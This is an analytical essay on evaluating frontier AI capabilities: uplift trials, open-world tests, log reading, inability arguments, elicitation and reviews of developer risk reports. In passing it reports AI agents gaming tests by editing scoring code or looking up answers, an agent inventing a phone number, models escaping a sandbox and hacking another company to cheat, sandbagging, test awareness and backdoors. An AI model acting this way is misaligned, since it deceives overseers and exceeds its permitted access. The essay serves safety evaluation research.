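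*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) advises against comparing uplift estimates from written, digital and laboratory studies directly. It recommends measuring finding information, planning, troubleshooting, physical work and recovery from failure separately. It also recommends separate results for different kinds of user, since a lone novice, a well-equipped group and a government begin with very different capabilities. Tests that fall between written and laboratory studies are starting to appear. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, introduces 100 tasks in which models interpret raw laboratory data, because tests based on the tidy images in scientific papers may miss the ambiguity of everyday results.

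Trials with people are slow. This one cost $1.9 million, which METR considers comparable to the cost of leading biology benchmarks, but it took a team of four more than a year. Four new frontier models came out while it was running. Under the EU chapter, at least 20 working days is appropriate for most evaluations. METR suggests running large trials perhaps twice a year and using them to check the quick tests that developers run before each release.

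### Open-world evaluations

Instead of making a sandbox more like the world, an evaluator can give the model a job in the world. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, call this an open-world evaluation and describe it along five dimensions:

- **Openness.** The model deals with live users, services or platforms instead of a sandbox.
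- **Complexity and duration.** The job would take a person days or weeks and has many steps that depend on one another.
- **Number of tasks.** There are only one or a few, so evaluators can study each closely.
- **Human intervention.** People may help the model past obstacles that have nothing to do with the ability under test.
- **Method of evaluation.** Evaluators mainly study the record of what the model did, instead of calculating one score over many runs.

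No single dimension is decisive. Kapoor and colleagues count Anthropic's C compiler experiment even though the agents worked in a sandbox. The agents had one very long job, which was to build a program that turns C source code into something a computer can run. They had human help, and the work was documented in detail.

In their own first experiment, an agent had to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. Besides programming, it had to write a privacy policy, fill in Apple's forms and get through its review. The agent succeeded, with one avoidable intervention when it forgot where it had stored some login details. It also invented a telephone number for Apple's reviewers. The run cost about $1,000, of which $25 went on programming and nearly all the rest on repeatedly checking whether Apple had finished its review. A benchmark of programming exercises would not have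 shown how the agent handled the forms, that it would invent a telephone number, or how much the waiting would cost.

These realistic evaluations are expensive, so their samples are small. At $1,000 a run, 200 runs would cost $200,000, and the C compiler project alone cost about $20,000. One success in one attempt excludes, with 95% confidence, only success rates below 5%. Kapoor and colleagues accept that such evaluations can't rank models, because one model's results may vary more from run to run than results differ between models. The evaluations are also hard to repeat, because the internet changes and an agent tested a year later may find an account of the earlier experiment online. Human help makes it harder to tell how much the agent achieved by itself, unless the evaluators record every intervention.

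Benchmarks, by contrast, give many comparable results from a controlled environment, but developers can train for them, and a pop-up window or a usage limit can stop a model from completing a task it has the skill to do. Kapoor and colleagues want evaluators to use both kinds of evaluation.

To assess dangerous capabilities, evaluators can use harmless tasks that require some of the same abilities, such as working for days without supervision, or test real systems with the owner's permission. Anthropic searched real software, the Firefox browser, for security flaws, but Kapoor and colleagues don't automatically count such work as an evaluation, because its main purpose was to get the flaws fixed.

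### Reading the record of each run

In any environment, a final score doesn't show how the model reached it. Evaluators can find this in the log, which records the instructions, the model's reasoning and actions, and its tools' responses. Kirgis and colleagues read hundreds of logs and compared their findings with reports from METR, AISI and others. They sorted the problems by three inferences people draw from a score: that the model has the ability, that the ability will be useful in practice, and that the model is safe to deploy.

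Some scores were too high. Agents in capture-the-flag exercises found the flag in online blog posts, programming agents looked up the correct repair in the project's version history, and others changed the scoring code to report success. In each case, the agent would get the same score as one that had solved the problem.

Other scores were too low. On some benchmarks, trouble with tools accounted for more than half of all failures. A scoring error in one set of METR tasks understated Claude Sonnet 4.5's result by 16%. Kirgis and colleagues also found that faulty and ambiguous tasks in an airline customer-service benchmark led to leading agents' performance being understated by nearly 50% when agents had to succeed on all five attempts at a task.

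Logs also help to predict results in another environment. A failure caused by a pop-up window that real users could close probably won't carry over, but one caused by the agent repeatedly losing track of its plan probably will. Some logs show partial progress that the score ignores. Others show runs that were scored as successes but that no customer would accept. For example, some agents refunded or charged customers more than double the correct amount.

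How much of a log an evaluator must read depends on the question. A few confirmed cases are enough to establish that an agent sometimes deletes data, but estimating how often it does so requires a systematic search. Logs from a long job can run to hundreds of millions of tokens, so evaluators need software to search them, and it may miss something. A log also covers only what happened, so an evaluator can't learn how defenders would have responded from a run on an undefended network.

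A model that recognises tests can behave systematically differently when it thinks it is being tested, and adding more test items won't average out this difference. AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. This figure comes from tests of the model's inclinations, so the rate in capability tests may be different, and a model that suspects a test doesn't necessarily change its behaviour.

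## What a success can establish

In outcome B of the invented example, the model solved all 60 exercises in three families and none of the 140 in the other seven. Whether this model can break into computer systems depends on what "can" means. Someone who requires only one success will say yes, and someone who requires success in all ten families will say no. Others will want to know how the model solved the 60 exercises before they decide.

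### Three meanings of "can"

A single success shows that it is possible for a model to do X, but not that the model has the ability to do X, because the success could be an accident. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, imagine a program that ignores its input and picks every token at random. It has some chance of producing any text, including a working attack. If it chooses from 100,000 tokens, it will produce a particular ten-token answer about once in 10^50 attempts. On the most permissive reading, where a model can do X if it has done X once, one such accident would be enough to give the program the ability.

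A stricter reading requires reliable success. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) similarly defines capability as a stable pattern of performance over groups of similar items. Anyone who uses this reading has to specify the items and the success rate. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) ties each capability to a stated set of inputs, and distinguishes capabilities that are absent, partially present and robustly present. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sets two cut-offs for the chance of success. Success is practically impossible below the lower one. Above the higher one, the model has the capability, and lucky guesses no longer explain its results. Between the two, the model succeeds only on some attempts.

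An average score does not show which of these descriptions applies. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) gives an example with ten tasks and four attempts at each. One imaginary model solves six tasks on every attempt and never solves the rest. Another solves nine tasks on some attempts, but none on all four. If the second model succeeds on 24 of its 40 attempts, both average 60%. If "can" means success on at least one attempt, the first model can do six tasks and the second can do nine. If it means success on every attempt, the first can still do six, but the second can do none.

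The stricter reading also requires much more evidence. To show with 95% confidence that a model succeeds at least 90% of the time, an evaluator needs 29 successes in a row on randomly drawn items, and to show a success rate of at least 99% with the same confidence, they need 299.

Even perfect reliability can be a coincidence. Harding and Sharadin describe a man called Kevin who correctly separates Ming vases from forgeries. He may have memorised those particular vases, or he may be picking out the ones in poor condition, which happen to be the forgeries. Either way, he would fail with other vases.

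Harding and Sharadin therefore propose that a model has a capability if, under at least one set of conditions, such as a suitable prompt and tools, it would reliably succeed whenever it "tried". In their sense, a model tries to do X if the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at doing X. This requires no will or intention.

Their test for this is that the output should change when the evaluator changes something that matters to X, and stay the same when the change doesn't matter to X. A model that adds 23 and 34 will give a different answer if 23 becomes 24, but the same answer if the word "plus" replaces the plus sign. A model instructed to answer 57 to every question also gets the original sum right, but it still answers 57 when the numbers change.

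In a security exercise, the evaluator could repair the flaw and run the exercise again. A model that had exploited the flaw would fail unless it found another way in, while a model that had memorised the flag would return the same flag. The evaluator would then discard the runs in which the model wasn't trying and measure its success rate in the rest.

If the evaluator discards almost every run under this procedure, the few that remain are weak evidence of a general ability. Behaviour alone also can't distinguish between two explanations that predict the same outputs, so Harding and Sharadin suggest looking inside the model as well. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* includes a definition under which a model can add if it contains a circuit that adds, even if that circuit is never active. This definition may be useful to someone studying how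 models work, but a safety evaluator can't use it to determine what an attacker could get the model to do.

Harding and Sharadin also leave out what people can do with a model, which they treat as a separate question. Inexperienced programmers might be able to write malicious software with a model's help, even if the model couldn't write it alone. Many capability thresholds concern this kind of joint ability.

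### Which meaning suits which harm

Harding and Sharadin note that, for some harmful capabilities, a single success may be reason for concern. Whether it is depends mainly on how much a failed attempt sets the attacker back.

Suppose an attack works 1% of the time. If failed attempts have no consequences, an attacker who tries 300 times has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. If each failure has a 5% chance of alerting defenders, who then permanently block the attacker, the chance of ever succeeding is about 17%. The permissive reading therefore suits attacks like searching a downloaded program for flaws, where the attacker can fail in private as often as they like.

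The attacker must also be able to recognise a success. An attacker can easily see whether an attack on a program has worked, but a novice who gets ten different laboratory plans from a model, only one of them correct, may have no way to tell which to follow.

Reliability matters more when the harm requires a long chain of steps. If a model succeeds at each of ten steps 90% of the time, and the steps are independent, it completes the whole chain

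0.9^10 ≈ 0.35,

or 35% of the time. So a model that looks reliable at every step still fails at the whole task in about two attempts out of three. To complete the chain 90% of the time, it would need a success rate of about 99% at each step.

Multiplying ten success rates measured in separate exercises assumes that success at each step is independent of success at the others. Suppose the model fails every step on one type of network, which makes up a tenth of all networks, and succeeds at every step on the rest. Its success rate is 90% at each step, and it completes the chain 90% of the time. If instead each attempt fails at exactly one step, and the failures are spread evenly over the ten, the rate at each step is still 90% but the model never completes the chain. If the evaluator measures how often the model passes each step after completing all the earlier ones, multiplying the rates gives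 the completion rate without assuming independence.

Recovery from mistakes changes the result just as much. If the model notices each failed step and can retry it once, with the same chance of success, its success rate per step rises to 99% and it completes the chain 90% of the time. Three fresh attempts at the whole chain, without retrying individual steps, would give a 72% chance of at least one success. A long task therefore requires high reliability only if mistakes are hard to notice or repair, for example because they set off an alarm or spoil weeks of laboratory work.

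In outcome B, three reliable techniques may be enough for a criminal who scans thousands of companies for any that are vulnerable to one of them. They would not be enough for someone who wants to break into one particular company and needs a technique from a fourth family at one step of the attack. The model's success rate at that step is probably close to zero, so its chance of completing the attack is too.

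Harding and Sharadin's account is most useful for predicting how a model will do on new items, because coincidental success is unlikely to carry over to them. The account also allows an ability to be specific to one setting, so a model that has memorised every answer it will ever need in that setting has the ability there, even if it would fail elsewhere.

### From a passed proxy to a dangerous ability

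In a dangerous-capability evaluation, the success is usually on a proxy task. To conclude that somebody could cause severe harm with the model, the evaluator needs three premises:

1. The score reflects the skill that the test is meant to measure, and not a shortcut.
2. The skill carries over from the proxy to the harmful task.
3. The steps that remain would not stop the attacker.

*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal et al., 2025) explains how shortcuts can undermine a test of whether a model can discover security flaws. A model that remembers the flaw from its training data or looks it up online shows only that it can use known flaws. Cutting off internet access stops the model from looking flaws up, but makes the test less realistic because real attackers have that access.

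The evaluator can avoid most of this trade-off by writing new exercises and keeping them private, so that the model can't remember or look up the answers. It also helps to define shortcuts narrowly. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns against "anthropocentric bias", which includes dismissing an ability because the model doesn't achieve it in a recognisably human way. A flaw that a model finds by trying thousands of inputs is as useful to an attacker as the same flaw found by an expert's reasoning.

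Cheating can be better evidence of danger than an honest success. CSIS describes an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, in which models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation escaped their isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, another AI company. They exploited a previously unknown flaw on the way and obtained information that helped them cheat on the evaluation. Any points they gained this way did not measure their ability to do the intended exercises, but the incident showed that they could attack a real company, which no score on those exercises could have shown.

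One objection to the second premise is that a proxy may leave out what makes the harmful task difficult. A model may be able to explain why an experiment failed when an expert describes it precisely, but not when a novice describes it vaguely and leaves out the crucial mistake. Evaluators can reduce this risk by choosing proxies for the parts of an attack that matter most. Gekker and colleagues recommend testing abilities that remove a bottleneck, cover the most challenging part of the work or let an attacker operate on a much larger scale. The Frontier Model Forum also suggests comparing proxy scores with results from realistic simulations of the whole threat, to learn which scores correspond to success in the simulations. But these simulations are so expensive that few results are available.

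A proxy can support one premise well and another badly. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's descriptions of several new exploratory tests. In Bio-Probe, the model estimates how likely an experiment is to support a hypothesis, and OpenAI compares its estimates with 21 unpublished results from seven academics. The model can't have memorised unpublished results, so a good score is unlikely to come from recall. But predicting the result of an experiment is very different from helping a novice carry one out. Another test asks the model to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms in a simulated laboratory. This is closer to the harmful task, but a simulation may leave out much of what goes wrong in a real laboratory.

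The third premise is often the weakest in biology. In CSIS's account, harm becomes feasible once an attacker has enough money, skills, equipment and materials. The attacker may already have some of these, and AI can supply some of what is missing. In August 2026, researchers used AI models to design bacteriophages, which are viruses that kill bacteria. They made nearly 300 of the designs, and 16 worked. As CSIS points out, the project required expert researchers, specially trained models, DNA synthesis and extensive laboratory screening. The result was impressive for AI, but it is poor evidence that a novice could do the same.

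A well-equipped attacker may lack only the knowledge that the model supplies, so anyone making a claim about danger should specify who the attacker is and what they already have. An attacker may also use a second model to fill gaps left by the first. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of combining a model that is good at generating ideas with another that is good at working out the details. In computer security, one model can sometimes carry out all the remaining steps, since they take place on computers.

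Uncertainty about the premises compounds. An evaluator who is 80% sure of the first premise, 80% sure of the second if the first is true, and 80% sure of the third if both are true should be only 51% sure of all three. The probability that the model is dangerous may be higher than this, because the model could help an attacker in a way that the proxy doesn't cover.

### "High" in biology without definitive evidence

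OpenAI faced this problem with ChatGPT agent, a system from July 2025 that could browse the web and use a computer. OpenAI treated it as "High" in biology and chemistry, the level for models that could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm, and activated the safeguards for that level. In its report on the system, OpenAI said it did "not have definitive evidence" that the model could provide such help and described the decision as precautionary.

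OpenAI has used tests of specialised knowledge as proxies for this threshold. The Frontier Model Forum mentions one used on the company's earlier Deep Research system, a set of virology troubleshooting questions with images on which OpenAI compared the system with medical professionals. A high score on such questions is good evidence that a model has the knowledge, but much weaker evidence that novices could use it or manage the rest of the work. The laboratory trial of novices with models from mid-2025 gives some reason to doubt both, but it was too small to be conclusive.

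OpenAI also treated the reasoning version of GPT-5 as High in biology and chemistry, and in 2026 it did the same for all three GPT-5.6 models, including Luna, the cheapest. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026), the two GPT-6.2 models from November have the same biology rating.

OpenAI made a stronger claim about GPT-6 Astra in cybersecurity, announcing in its *Safety overview* (2026) that the model "meets our Critical threshold". Astra attacked real software, including the hardened browser and operating system, so OpenAI hardly had to assume that the skill would carry over from a proxy. Nobody can safely run an equally direct test in biology, so the evidence there may always be weaker, even if models become much more capable.

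### Acting before the evidence is conclusive

The case for acting on such evidence rests on how bad each of the two possible mistakes would be. If safeguards would prevent a harm a thousand times as great as the burden they impose, they are worth having once the probability of that harm exceeds 0.1%. If an evaluator is about 50% sure of the argument from a proxy, the probability is far above that threshold, even after allowing for how few people would attempt such an attack. The Frontier Model Forum applies similar reasoning to testing, saying that developers may include too many models in further assessments because missing a harmful capability is worse than running an unnecessary test.

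Waiting for better evidence would also leave the public using the unprotected model for as long as a trial with people took. OpenAI's precaution was fairly mild, since the company still released ChatGPT agent.

Treating biology as a serious risk also gives people a reason to check whether the safeguards work. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an outside assessment that found a gap before the model's release. With OpenAI's separate biological filters switched off, an early version rarely refused requests in a test about evading biological screening, though versions with the full safeguards refused them all. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI provided an updated version that refused every request even without the filters.

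Critics can reply that a "High" rating based on proxies overstates the danger. Many readers will take it to mean that the model can help a novice make a weapon, although the developer has only failed to rule this out. The label also becomes less informative when it applies to nearly every new model. OpenAI's flagship and its cheapest GPT-5.6 model have the same biology rating, and so do models released more than a year apart.

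Overstating the danger also does practical harm. Gekker and colleagues warn that an evaluation that is too strict can restrict a model's benefits and lose people's trust before a real danger appears. They also recommend setting thresholds so that experts who have seen the results can agree on whether a model has crossed them, and settling any arguments about the definition at the design stage. OpenAI's biology threshold is hard to apply this way, because two experts could accept the same scores and still disagree about whether the model would "meaningfully" help a novice.

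These complaints are more convincing as criticism of the label than of the decision to add safeguards. A precaution can be reasonable even if the danger turns out to have been small, but it is hard to defend if no result could end it. A developer could address much of the criticism by marking each rating as "reached" or "not ruled out", and by stating before the tests which results would lead it to lower the rating. For the biology threshold, one such result might be a trial large enough to detect a modest benefit, in which novices with the model did no better than novices with only the internet.

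## What a failure can rule out

In outcome A of the invented example, the model solved none of the 200 security exercises. Its developer might conclude that the model needs no extra safeguards because nobody could use it to break into the company's network. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) calls this an "inability argument", meaning an argument that a system poses no unacceptable risk because it isn't capable enough to cause serious harm, even if it tries.

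### The argument and its premises

When the evidence comes from tests, the argument needs four premises:

1. The model scored below a threshold on the proxy tasks.
2. The evaluators got at least as much out of the model as anyone who might misuse it could.
3. A model that can do the harmful task can also do the proxy tasks, either because they are no harder or because they are steps that the harmful task requires.
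4. Nothing that becomes available after release will close the gap between the model's score and the threshold.

If the last three premises are true, a model that could do the harmful task would have passed. This one didn't pass, so it can't do the harmful task.

Because of the third premise, a failure is most reassuring when the proxy test is easy, whereas a success is most alarming when the test is at least as hard as the real attack. A model that can't solve entry-level exercises is unlikely to defeat a hardened network, but one that fails only expert-level exercises may still be able to attack an unpatched server. The 200 failures in outcome A are therefore much more reassuring if the exercises were simple.

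Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, work through an inability argument for cyberattacks. The threat they consider is that a technical non-expert, with the model's help, finds or exploits flaws in critical national infrastructure as well as a cybersecurity apprentice would. They turn this threat into two sets of capture-the-flag exercises, one for finding flaws and one for exploiting them. The developer must then show that non-experts with the model score below apprentice level. The template lists the assumptions behind each step and the "defeaters", or reasons the step might fail.

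A score alone is not enough to establish even the first premise. To set the threshold, the evaluators need to know how well apprentices and non-experts do without the model, and volunteers in a study may not behave like real attackers. Goemans and colleagues also warn that a developer who wants to release a model has an incentive to choose exercises that the model does badly on.

### How much elicitation is enough

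The amount of elicitation needed depends on who might cause the harm. Barnett and Thiergart (*Declare and Justify*, 2024) think the second premise may be defensible for misuse, because evaluators only have to elicit more from the model than attackers can. Evaluators can use a version that doesn't refuse requests and train it further on the task, while the public gets only monitored access. This advantage disappears if attackers obtain the model's weights, because they can then run and modify the model themselves. Government hackers may also have private collections of software flaws to train it on.

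If the worry is that the model will cause harm by itself, there is no human attacker for evaluators to outdo, so they have to bring out nearly everything the model can do. Barnett and Thiergart see no clear way to show that evaluators have done so.

A model can score far higher with good elicitation than with ordinary elicitation. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a set of buffer overflows, flaws that let an attacker write data outside the memory set aside for it. With a new scaffold called Project Naptime, the same model exploited 71% in one attempt and 100% when allowed several. Later models have shown similarly large gains from better scaffolds, including Claude Opus 5 on the ARC-AGI-3 games and GPT-5.4 in Brainfuck.

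Goemans and colleagues suggest that evaluators keep improving the prompts, tools and training until they see no more avoidable failures and further work brings little benefit. They also suggest setting the threshold low enough to leave a safety margin. Both measures help, but neither would certainly have caught the GPT-4 Turbo case. Further work on a poor scaffold may bring little benefit just before somebody invents a better one. A threshold of 50%, lowered to 20% by a 30-point margin, would still have classified a score of 5% as safe.

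Further training is also limited because it requires examples of success. Evaluators can train a model on known software flaws, but they have no examples of undiscovered kinds of flaw. A model might also deliberately underperform on a test, which would make its score misleading however good the scaffold was.

Outside evaluators depend on the developer for much of the evidence that elicitation was adequate. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes an "assurance checklist" of questions that OpenAI answered about GPT-5. The answers made METR more confident that its capability measurements were not misleading.

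Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations can't establish an upper bound on what a model can do. This is right if an upper bound means a guarantee, but a failure can still be good evidence. How good depends on how often the tests would miss an ability that the model has. Suppose an evaluator starts out thinking that there is a 50% chance that the model has the ability, and that a model without it would certainly fail. If the tests miss the ability 20% of the time, a failure lowers the chance that the model has it to

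(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 17%.

If evaluators start with a 50% chance that a model has an ability, and their tests miss the ability 80% of the time when it is present, a failure lowers that chance only to 44%. Evaluators could estimate how often they miss abilities by comparing their first test results for older models with the abilities people have found in those models over years of exploration.

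### Easier for whom

The third premise has two versions. If the proxy is a step that the harmful task requires, a model that can't do the step can't do the whole task alone. If the proxy is merely easier than the harmful task, the argument relies on an assumption about the order in which models acquire abilities.

The first version fails if there is another way to do the harm. A model that can't write working attack code might still help with a break-in by writing an email that persuades an employee to reveal a password. The attacker may also be able to do the missing step without the model. Claude Mythos Preview got stuck in the office part of AISI's simulated industrial network, but that showed little about what it could do for someone who already had access to the control equipment.

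Goemans and colleagues use the second version when they advise testing the "easiest" threats, which require the least sophisticated skills. They argue that a model that can't help with those is unlikely to be dangerous elsewhere. This is plausible when the abilities are closely related. For example, Barnett and Thiergart say a model will probably learn basic programming before it can write complicated code with a hidden back door.

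Tasks that are easy for people can be hard for models. In spring 2026, leading models scored below 1% on the ARC-AGI-3 games, which members of the public had finished. That same spring, AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview solved 73% of expert-level security exercises. It would have been a serious mistake to assume that a model must be able to finish the games before it can hack. An evaluator who relies on a ranking of tasks by difficulty should therefore base it on the results of other models, preferably ones trained in a similar way.

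Skills can also combine. A model that scores below the thresholds for finding flaws and for exploiting them may still be dangerous to a company if it does both fairly well and can try many targets. Goemans and colleagues list such interactions among the defeaters of their template.

Developers cannot write a proxy for an attack that nobody has imagined, so the template separates conventional attacks, which they can test for, from novel ones, which they have to watch for after release.

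### What changes after the test

After a model's release, people build new scaffolds for it, connect it to new tools and use more tokens on each attempt. AISI's network results were still improving at 100 million tokens, so a model that fails with a smaller budget may soon succeed with a larger one.

For novel attacks, Goemans and colleagues want evidence that the developer is monitoring how people use the model, will revise its safety case if the threat changes, and can take the model offline quickly. They point out that harm may occur faster than the developer can react, and that a company has strong commercial reasons not to withdraw a product. Withdrawal doesn't work if the weights are public, because other people have copies.

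Some developers also use a failure to argue that the next model will be safe to train. They look for a "precursor", a milder ability that they expect to appear before the dangerous one. Suppose that the dangerous ability follows the precursor after g months, that the developer tests every t months and that safeguards take r months to build. In the worst case, the precursor appears just after a test. The developer discovers it t months later and has the safeguards ready r months after that, so they are in time only if

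t + r ≤ g.

With tests every three months and safeguards that take four, a gap of six months is one month too short.

Nobody knows g in advance, and it can be small. In ARC Prize's minimal scaffold, the best official score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 0.5% to 62.7% in about half a year. According to Barnett and Thiergart, the warning can also fail if the dangerous ability doesn't need the precursor, or if a single improvement in training produces both at once. In the second case, more frequent tests don't help, because the first model to show the warning sign is already dangerous.

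Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to require developers to publish and justify all of these assumptions, with outside experts checking the justifications. Publication would be a clear improvement, since readers could see which assumption they disagreed with. They also make the much more demanding proposal that development should stop if the justifications are inadequate, and they think developers can't yet justify several of the assumptions.

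### Wider claims need more premises

An evaluator can use the four premises to infer a claim about harm directly from a score. The evaluator can also widen the claim in stages, adding a premise at each stage.

| Claim | Premise added |
|---|---|
| The model solved none of these 200 exercises | The scoring was correct |
| It would rarely solve other exercises from the same task | The 200 were a random sample of the task |
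| It would rarely solve exercises in a different mix | The test included every type in the new mix, and the success rate on each type stays the same |
| It would rarely solve exercises of types that nobody tested | The tested types were a random sample of all types, or the others are at least as hard for this model |
| It would rarely succeed in other environments | Nothing in those environments makes success easier |

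The upper bounds in the invented example rise as the claim gets broader. They are 1.5% for new exercises in the same equal mix, 14% for exercises from only one of the tested families, and 26% for untested families. No such calculation is possible for a new environment.

A failure can carry over to a new environment more easily than a success. An undefended sandbox is easier to attack than the same network with a security team, so a model that fails in the sandbox will almost certainly fail against the team. External validity is a problem for a failure only where the test was harder than real use, for example because the model had worse tools, less time or no human partner. An evaluator who expects to argue from failure should therefore make the test easy by leaving out the defenders, supplying good tools and allowing a large budget.

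Developers often need only one of the narrower claims. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) proposes a "Validity Case", in which a company must substantiate its claim and rely on it only as far as the evidence allows. Under this proposal, a system's provider supplies evidence about its capabilities and known limits, and whoever deploys the system has to justify using that evidence in their own setting. The company in the invented example would then have to show that its own network resembles the tested ones.

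### A hidden block of exceptions

Every claim in the table except the first uses the word "rarely". Wu and colleagues prove that testing can support the stronger claim that a model never succeeds, or succeeds on at most a handful of inputs, only if the evaluator tries a large share of all the inputs or makes some assumption about the model.

Their proof works by counting. Suppose that an input is a string of 20 binary digits, so there are 2^20, or 1,048,576, possible inputs. An evaluator wants to know how many of them the model solves and will accept an error of up to 50. Now imagine two models:

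- The first fails on every input.
- The second fails on every input except for one unbroken block of 101, which could be anywhere.

Until a test lands in the block, both models produce exactly the same results. The evaluator therefore learns nothing from the early tests about where to look next, and a clever adaptive strategy has no advantage over a fixed list. Each test has about 101 chances in 1,048,576 of landing in the block, so 2,595 tests find it with a probability of at most

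2,595 × 101 / 1,048,576 ≈ 25%.

At least three times in four, then, the evaluator sees 2,595 failures whichever model they have. An estimate of 50 or fewer is off by more than 50 for the second model, and an estimate of 51 or more is off by more than 50 for the first. If a coin toss decided which model they received, they would be wrong in at least half of these cases, or at least 37.5% of the time overall.

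The general theorem replaces 20 digits with n and the permitted error of 50 with M. No method can reach a two-thirds chance of being right for every model if the number of tests, T, satisfies

T × (2M + 1) ≤ 2^(n−2).

The limit on T, the number of tests, doubles with each extra binary digit. For inputs of 40 digits, enough to encode five ordinary characters of text, about 2.7 billion tests would be too few to estimate the number of exceptions to within 50.

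Restricting the argument to simple models doesn't exclude the second model, because a very small program can check whether an input lies between two fixed numbers. Wu and colleagues state the theorem for models that are right everywhere except in the block, but the counting is the same for a model that is right only in the block.

The theorem doesn't contradict the bounds from random samples, which can show that a model rarely succeeds but not that it never does. If the evaluator had drawn the 2,595 inputs at random, they could say with 95% confidence that the model solves at most about 1,200 of the million. The true number, 101, is well within that limit.

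The difference matters only if somebody can find the exceptions. An attacker who knows no more than the evaluator has the same trouble finding them, but thousands of attackers can together run far more tests, and some will know where to look. For example, if the 101 inputs all concern one brand of router, people who attack that brand will soon find them.

### The structure of real models

One reply is that a trained model's abilities aren't distributed at random. Wu and colleagues agree that such structure can help the evaluator, and give an example. A parity rule reports whether a chosen set of the input's binary digits contains an odd number of ones. Any two different parity rules disagree on exactly half of all inputs. If the evaluator knows that the model follows some parity rule, a wrong rule has a 50% chance of being exposed by each random test and about a one-in-a-million chance of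 passing 20.

Language models probably fall between these extremes. Their scores on different tasks tend to rise together, and the models that Honarvar and colleagues tested could still solve security exercises after every name in the code had changed. Both findings suggest that abilities usually extend over many related inputs, so a test has a good chance of detecting them.

However, some abilities are isolated. A model that has memorised one attack can carry it out and fail at everything similar. Somebody can also train a backdoor into a model, so that it behaves differently when the prompt contains a secret phrase. An evaluator would have almost no chance of guessing a long phrase at random.

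The reply therefore doesn't settle the matter. An evaluator who relies on structure has to say what it is and offer evidence that this model has it. Knowing what the developer trained the model on would help, because it would suggest where isolated abilities are likely to be. The theorem also applies only to evaluators who see only the model's answers. It doesn't limit what they might learn from the training data or the model's internal workings, although ruling out an ability from either is also hard.

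### No higher than a safe model

The safety chapter of the EU's code of practice allows a comparative version of the inability argument. A developer may treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" for a particular risk if it scores no higher than a safe reference model on any relevant benchmark, apart from a negligible margin of error. The developer can then skip the independent outside evaluation that the chapter otherwise requires for that risk.

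The scores alone are not enough. The developer must also foresee no materially different way the harm could happen, and know of no difference in the model's design, abilities, inclinations, tools or safeguards that could be expected to raise the risk. It must also leave a margin for uncertainty. The reference model must have gone through the chapter's full risk assessment or have been on the market before the chapter was published. The developer must know the reference model well and have no reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

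Comparing two models avoids some of the difficulties of an absolute threshold. The evaluator doesn't have to say which score corresponds to a dangerous ability, and a flawed proxy is flawed for both models. Poor elicitation also distorts the result less, provided that better methods would help both models about equally.

A model can still score lower on the chosen benchmarks and higher elsewhere. In Boglioni and colleagues' sentence-pair experiments, OLMo2 scored below OPT on two of the shifted collections but about 20 points above it on two others. Requiring a lower score on every benchmark is safer than requiring a lower average, but it doesn't protect against differences that none of the benchmarks detect.

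Chance also makes the comparison difficult. If two models are equally good and the developer runs ten independent benchmarks, the new model will almost certainly score higher on at least one, so the rule would be useless without some tolerance. Conversely, if the new model's true success rate is 60% and the reference model's is 55%, the new model will fail to score higher on a 200-item test about one time in six, assuming the two sets of results are independent.

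What a failure can rule out therefore depends heavily on the further conditions. They are easiest to meet for a smaller version of the reference model, trained on the same data by the same methods, and much harder to meet for a model with a new design or one that the developer has trained intensively on software security. Even when they are met, "no known differences" is weaker than "no differences", and its value depends on how hard the developer has looked for them.

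### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues at length that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims that nobody intended. Its first claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", broadly the ability to do harm without being caught. The report lists as limitations that these capabilities may be stronger than Anthropic believes and could change suddenly as models grow.

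*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed this argument for METR in October. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or its efforts to give the models good aims. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review's publication, though it removed nothing.

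This is an inability argument about what models might do by themselves, the kind Barnett and Thiergart consider hardest to justify. METR's conclusion is defensible because it is only a best guess that the risk is low, which can rest on a broad impression of what current models can do and where they fail. Ruling the risk out would require the missing premises about elicitation and difficulty.

METR had used similar reasoning in 2025, when its review of a pilot report on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 relied partly on the models' limited capabilities. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covers the February 2026 report, METR accepted that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 or weaker models was very low. But it didn't think the report adequately supported this conclusion, and pointed to later evidence of what the model couldn't do.

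An argument that risk is low because models have limited capabilities holds only while those limits remain. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) assessed the August report's argument about automated research, using extensive non-public data on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but this time it found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.
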